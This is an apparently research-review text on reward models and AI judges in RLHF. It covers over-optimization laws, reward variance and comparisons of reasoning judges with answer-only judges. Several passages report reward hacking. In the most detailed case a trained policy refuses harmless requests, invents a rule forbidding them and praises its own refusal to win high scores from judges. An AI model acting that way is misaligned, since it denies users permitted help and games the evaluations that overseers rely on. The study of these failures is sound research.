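Most of these methods are too recent to have contributed to progress before ChatGPT. The use of a language model to make comparisons dates from the last weeks of 2022, and DPO's implicit reward from May 2023. The trained reasoning judges, the endogenous reward and *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared between April and July 2025. Some of the ideas behind these methods are older, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the 2021 version of inverse reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues use.

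Publication dates do not show when laboratories started using a method or how much they used it. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues listed training policies with their judge as future work. By January 2026, Wang and colleagues called reinforcement learning on preference data the mainstream way to train judges that write out their reasons. The standard recipe still included the scoring layer in 2026, however.

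OpenAI's paper gives the most detailed account of a laboratory using written criteria as rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria. For example, when the assistant plans a software update for warehouse robots, one criterion is that it "state the residual risk plainly", which no unit test could check.

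These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. This was an experiment, and the paper does not present it as the method for training a released product.

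To test whether the conversations or the rewards caused the gains, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations with a generic reward for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained on the specific criteria improved on seven, so the conversations alone cannot explain the gains. But because the two rewards measured different things, the experiment shows the value of a better standard and doesn't test whether judging the same standard more accurately would help.

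## From a better judge to a better model

To test whether a more accurate judge produces a better policy, researchers must measure the true quality of the policy's answers at many points during training. Asking people every time would be very expensive, so most experiments use a large "gold" judge whose scores are treated as the truth. Researchers train smaller reward models to imitate the gold judge, train a policy against one of them, and then use the gold judge to score the policy's answers.

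### Measuring over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design for the first careful measurement of over-optimization. Its gold judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these reward models by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

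One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a reward model with 12 million parameters picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which the gold judge scored 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado. It scored that answer 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold judge scored it −0.34. From 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, which the gold judge scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold judge makes mistakes too.

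Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and $R$ the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. They depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

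$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Beyond the peak, the gold score falls. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-n sampling, and at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for the 64 answers that WebGPT used. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. KL divergence also grows at very different rates under the two methods, so the same $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimization.

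### What a larger reward model adds

Larger reward models led to higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for reward models of every size, but $\beta$ fell as they grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 1 and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4. The peak moves from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$, and the gain there rises from 1.4 to 1.8. But at $d=1$ the gain is 1 for both. A larger reward model therefore helps mostly by letting training continue longer before quality falls, so a short run could miss most of the benefit. This may be one reason OpenAI's small reward models seemed to work as well as larger ones in preliminary InstructGPT experiments.

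Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If a score is the true quality plus independent random noise, then choosing the highest scores partly selects for lucky noise. When quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

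With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This noise lowers $\alpha$ but cannot make the true quality fall. The fall comes from errors on answers unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower $\beta$ because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

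More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. So within one model family and one kind of data, reward models that predict comparisons better may well be better for training.

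Collecting fresh comparisons during training could increase the gain more than using a larger reward model. If training has $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, four stages would raise the gain at $d=2.7$ from 1.4 to 3.2. This assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

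Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

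Over-optimization also appears at commercial scale. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance in which test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. The run used a language-model judge that compared each answer with a strong reference answer. For policies with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters, the judge rated the policy's answer above the reference on about 90% of newly collected prompts. The researchers read the answers and found that many exploited the judge and were worse than the reference. This was more common and more severe at higher scores. Programs that check answers were the most resistant to such exploitation, followed by judges given a correct answer for comparison.

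### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Over-optimization comes from a reward model's mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can also be a poor teacher without making any. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distance between them, which the researchers measure with the reward variance:

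$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy writes only two answers to a prompt, each half of the time. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both models rank the better answer higher, so both are perfectly accurate. The first model's scores are each 0.005 from their average, so their variance is 0.000025. The second model's scores are each 0.5 from their average, so their variance is 0.25.

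Let $p$ be the probability of the better answer, and suppose that a single parameter $\theta$ controls it through $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})$$

At $p=0.5$ this is 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second, so the first pushes the policy towards the better answer a hundredth as strongly. Razin and colleagues proved a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. A variance 10,000 times smaller makes this minimum time about 22 times longer. The lower bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

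A second theorem, for a simplified setting where every answer has its own adjustable parameter, shows that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Another reward model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly and still improve the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer far above all the others. Which answers are likely depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may improve another very slowly.

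### What normalization changes

The low variance in the two-answer example is partly due to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 turns 0.50 and 0.51 into 50 and 51 and raises the variance to 0.25. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, the variance is still low if most of a reward model's range is taken up by answers the policy never writes.

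Many recent training runs go further and normalize the rewards separately for each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. With one copy of each answer in the group, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 0 and 1. The difference between the two reward models disappears.

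However, normalization can also amplify noise. If the two answers are equally good and the gap of 0.01 is just noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference. Normalization also leaves the relative spacing within a group unchanged. If a terrible answer with a score of 0 joins the answers that scored 0.50 and 0.51, the normalized rewards are about −1.41, 0.69 and 0.73. The policy learns to avoid the terrible answer but learns almost nothing about which of the other two is better. And if all the scores in a group are identical, there is no difference to enlarge.

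### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, with accuracy in percent.

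| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed gold scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the gold scores themselves. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they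 illustrate the theorem but don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner than with the gold scores, and it could fall. With more accurate reward models, the policy also typically needed to change less to reach a given quality. In a separate test with published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. A good reward model for training therefore needs both accuracy and variance. Best-of-n sampling is an exception. It uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

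The table also shows that accuracy depends on whose answers the reward model judges. The reward model trained on dataset answers was the most accurate of the five on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar problem with public benchmarks. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on the prompts used in training, and it correlated negatively with policy quality.

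*R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. It used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the one trained with the larger judge collapsed.

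### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The task was creative writing, which no program can check. The researchers first trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it reached 79% accuracy. This model, which answers without reasoning, served as the gold judge and labeled about 21,800 other pairs of stories. The researchers used those labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

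The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and the DPO loss made the winning story more likely. The gold judge compared stories from many stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

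At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did on the fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the answer-only judges produced better policies. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was, comparing each policy at its best.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
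|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

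Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final one, which had 82.3%. In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size clearly over-optimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. On average, policies lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, but only 60 with answer-only judges.

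The researchers suggest one way in which a judge can be more accurate and still teach worse. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse story, each measured relative to the reference model. When a judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

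where $\beta$ is the DPO coefficient. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. Scattered mistakes push the policy in many directions and partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while mistakes that all favor the same habit add up. A judge with a few consistent mistakes can therefore do more damage than one with many scattered mistakes. The experiment did not measure whether reasoning judges make more consistent mistakes.

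Making the judge larger clearly helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average gold rating over the five best points in training was 1,467 for an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,513 for an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 for a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

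Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of judge type and model sizes. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size added about 136 Elo points and doubling the policy's size about 176, equivalent to win rates of 69% and 73%. With reasoning judges, the gains were about 116 and 119 points. The formula has six fitted coefficients for 16 data points, so its close fit is not strong evidence that it would predict new cases.

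The reasoning and answer-only judges also differ in how they were trained. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict. An added bonus for judging both orders of a pair correctly had no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group and GRPO's normalization canceled the doubling. The experiment therefore compares two complete training methods and cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

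All the models belonged to the Qwen3 family. A high gold rating did not always mean varied or original writing. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. The researchers also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It preferred the stories from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), which is too close to even to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

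### When the policy fools the gold judge

A study by Meta and Yale, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict these results. Its gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores, then used the judges to train three policies by GRPO on a broad mixture of instructions.

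Every policy trained with an answer-only judge over-optimized. Most ended with the highest possible score from their own judge and a poor score from the gold judge. With larger answer-only judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

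The researchers then read the answers. In the case they describe in most detail, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, and the gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but it kept working.

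The trick also worked on a different judge with a different format. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once policies could manipulate a reward model. This 8-billion-parameter policy learned to manipulate much larger judges by trial and error.

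Accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which judges would give this result. The table shows how closely some judges agreed with the gold judge (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold score changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only, 14 billion, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
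| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Failed to reach high scores |

The judges that led to rising gold scores had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone led to the same kind of over-optimization as answer-only judges. Policies trained with judges that had learned from shorter reasoning, averaging about 40 or 200 tokens instead of nearly 1,000, also had lower gold scores on average.

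A likely explanation is that the small judge, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning, also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge exploits the gold judge as well. The rising gold scores therefore show that the imitation was good, but the policy may not have improved.

### A larger reward model in a working recipe

NVIDIA's experiments avoid part of this problem because they include tests with checkable answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. On RewardBench, the smallest reward model scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%.

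The reward models differed only slightly in accuracy, but the difference in training was larger. With scores corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, an earlier version of the benchmark in the Meta and Yale study. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much lower with the correction than without it, because it had raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the larger reward model.

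The larger reward model also helped with mathematics, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. The policy trained with it was about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, which is at most about one more of the competition's 30 problems. On code, the difference was within 1%. The training prompts for this stage included no mathematics or competitive programming. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, presumably because the reward model judges mathematics less reliably than a program that checks the answer.

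Smaller reward models made training less stable. A run with the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 350 steps. Two changes extended this to 950 steps: averaging the loss over each answer before averaging across answers, and squashing the normalized rewards into the range from −1 to 1 so that extreme scores had less influence. A run with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different 8-billion-parameter policy needed neither these changes nor a KL penalty.

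Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are useful for rejecting bad reward models. Those with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest score did not guarantee the best policy. Most of their reward models scored above 90%, and at that level, how easily a policy could exploit them mattered more.

### Where the experiments agree and differ

In the experiments of Gao, Raychev, Liu and Wang, a larger judge of the same kind usually trained a better policy or delayed over-optimization. This supports part of the argument that better language models make better teachers. But the gain did not come simply from higher accuracy on a fixed test, and the studies that compared different kinds of judges found that the more accurate judge could train the worse policy.

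The studies disagree about how much it helps to keep the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent over-optimization with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold rating from the weakest of five settings. Wang and colleagues, however, recommend a KL penalty when training collapses early. These findings are compatible if the penalty mainly prevents sudden collapse and does nothing to correct the judge's mistakes.

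The two studies disagree most sharply about whether reasoning helps a judge, but much of their evidence is compatible. Raychev's reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu's study. In both studies, the best judges worked most like the gold judge. Raychev's best judges answered without reasoning, as the gold judge did, while Liu's had copied their gold judge's lengthy reasoning. The gold score may therefore partly measure how closely a judge shares the gold judge's preferences, including its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result and propose comparing their gold judge with the model it was built from, on stories from early and late in training. People would still need to read the stories to establish which policy writes better ones.

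## What the gains from RLHF consist of

People may prefer a model's answers after RLHF for several reasons. The base model may already have been able to give good answers and needed only a little more training to give them consistently. The reward model may have judged well because of the representations it learned in pretraining. The comparisons may have contained information that any competent reward model would have learned. Or reinforcement learning may have made better use of the comparisons than a simpler method could. The argument about language models as judges holds only if the reward model's representations account for a large share of the gain.

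### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Each possible cause needs an experiment of its own, which changes one ingredient and keeps the rest.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model the policy starts from | Reward model, prompts, training algorithm |
| Reward model's representations | The language model under the reward model | Comparisons, starting policy, prompts, algorithm |
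| Feedback data | The number, source or quality of the comparisons | Language model under the reward model, starting policy, algorithm |
| Optimization | Reinforcement learning, in favor of DPO, best-of-n sampling or imitation of the preferred answers | Comparisons, starting policy |

Even perfect experiments might not give each cause a fixed share, because the causes interact. Take four training runs with invented scores:

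| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 50 | 52 |
| New base model | 60 | 66 |

The new judge adds 2 points with the old base model and 6 with the new one. The total gain is 16 points, and there is no single correct answer to how many of them the judge explains. One convention, the Shapley value, averages over the two orders in which a developer could make the changes. It gives 4 points to the judge and 12 to the base model:

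$$\tfrac12\big[(52-50)+(66-60)\big]=4,\qquad \tfrac12\big[(60-50)+(66-52)\big]=12$$

Someone who knows only the 50 and the 66 can't work this out.

The interaction also matters for forecasts. In this example, improving the judge produces a larger gain when the base model is better, so judges would contribute more as base models improve. If the gain instead shrank with better base models, judges would contribute less with each generation.

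### Preference ratings and exam scores

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model before and after RLHF. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. The prompts included worked examples from similar exams, so the base model did not lose points for misunderstanding the task. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

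RLHF did improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the version after RLHF was much better. RLHF also made the model's stated probabilities less reliable. On a set of exam-style questions, the typical gap between those probabilities and its actual accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

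A gain of 0.3 points on exams can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3, because exam scores measure only whether the model chose the right letter. A person comparing two answers also notices whether each one deals with the request and stops at a sensible point, and a model can get much better at both without learning more about the subject. So RLHF can greatly improve a model's preference ratings without greatly improving its problem-solving.

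The exam comparison is more than three years old. It is still a useful measurement of RLHF before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code became a major part of training, but it does not show what later training adds to a model today.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran experiments similar to those in the table of causes. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Better data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general areas. A larger reward model improved mathematics by up to 5% but other areas only marginally. Each figure is the largest difference they found, so the figures can't be added up into shares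 of a total.

On this evidence, a developer in 2024 gained more from better comparisons than from a better reward model. However, some of the best comparisons came from a language model. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the strongest results, contains GPT-4's ratings of answers on several qualities. Part of the apparent benefit of better data may therefore come from a better judge, which rated answers when the dataset was made instead of during training.

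Later that year, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a study from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, measured the reward model's contribution more directly. Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train the same 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, sampling four answers to each prompt. The table shows the policy's scores in percent.

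| Test | Before reinforcement learning | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

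In this experiment, reinforcement learning with the smaller reward model added 1.6 points on average. The larger reward model added another 1.2, about two fifths of the small total gain. Sampling 16 answers to each prompt instead of four raised the average by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model but by only 0.1 with the larger one, so the gains from more samples and a larger reward model overlap. Replacing PPO with GRPO changed the average by at most 0.3 points.

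Most of that gain concerns correctness rather than human preferences. About 60% of the study's data was mathematics and code, and for these tasks the reward models learned from labels that marked each solution as correct or incorrect. The larger reward model was probably better at spotting wrong solutions. Hou and colleagues also tested the policies on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general helpfulness, with its reasoning questions removed, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. They suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference data.

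The reward models could also recognize better answers than the policies learned to write. Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers raised scores on the reasoning tests much more than reinforcement learning did. Longer training did little to close the gap. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, while scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then almost stopped. Some of the limit must therefore come from the optimization, and a better reward model alone would not remove it.

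Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. The gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred because the smaller reward model was too weak to train such a large policy. The larger policy may instead have had fewer mistakes left to correct.

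Measuring gains in percentage points may also exaggerate the decline. The small policy started at an average of about 32% on those tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. If the largest policy started at 70% (an invented figure), a gain of 1.9 points would have removed 6.3% of its errors. Either way, the result doesn't support the hope that a given judge becomes more valuable as base models improve.

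Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, came closest to testing a full grid of policies and judges. They made ten starting policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B by varying the amount of training data, and ran RLHF on every pairing. The models answered questions from Stack Exchange, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Improving the reward model or the starting policy generally improved the results up to a threshold, beyond which improving either one brought no further gain.

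To find out why, the researchers took answers to 1,000 prompts from two of the policies and had both people and the best reward model choose between them. The reward model disagreed with the people on 35% to 40% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. It was much better at telling good answers from bad ones in the existing datasets. Not all of the disagreement comes from reward model errors, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27% of the time. But when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the people disagreed and ran the training again, the policy improved significantly, so the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers was evidently one of the bottlenecks.

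Every model in this grid came from the same pretrained network, so the grid shows the effect of more training data, not of richer representations. Ahrabian and colleagues instead fitted 40 different language models to the same comparisons, but they did not train policies against the resulting reward models. Combining the two designs would test the argument about rich representations directly. The experiment would use one starting policy, one set of comparisons, and reward models of equal size built on older and newer language models.

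### Drawing out abilities or adding them

If later training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, then most of the result's quality comes from the base model, however good the judge. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case for this view. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers, with no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning. People rated its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The paper proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

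LIMA and the models it was compared with had different base models, so the comparison doesn't measure what RLHF would have added to LIMA. It also relies on preference ratings, which are sensitive to style and format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used benchmarks with objective answers and found that performance kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law, so a thousand examples may be enough to teach a model how to talk to people but far too few to make it good at mathematics.

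The policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each answer under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, but language models give every text some small probability. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 2 points more than all the others. At $\beta=0.1$, its relative probability grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the ideal policy almost always writes it. In theory, the difference between drawing out an ability and adding one is therefore a matter of degree.

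In a real run, the policy has to write an answer before any judge can reward it. If it samples eight answers to a prompt, the chance that the brilliant one is among them is 0.0008%. When that answer is missing, a perfect judge does no better than a poor one, because neither has that answer to score. But if the policy learns a useful step on easier problems, the step becomes more likely on hard ones too, and answers that were once too rare to be sampled start to appear.

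Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far this goes in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt succeeds with probability

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

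The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

Training can make a model more reliable on average while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

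Critics replied that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had a language model check the reasoning and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed. Guessing cannot fully explain the original result, because Yue and colleagues also found that the base models caught up in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests.

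Another reply was that the earlier training runs had been too short. At NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. *ProRL* reports that the trained model solved some kinds of problems on which the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model was not strictly a base model, because it had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model.

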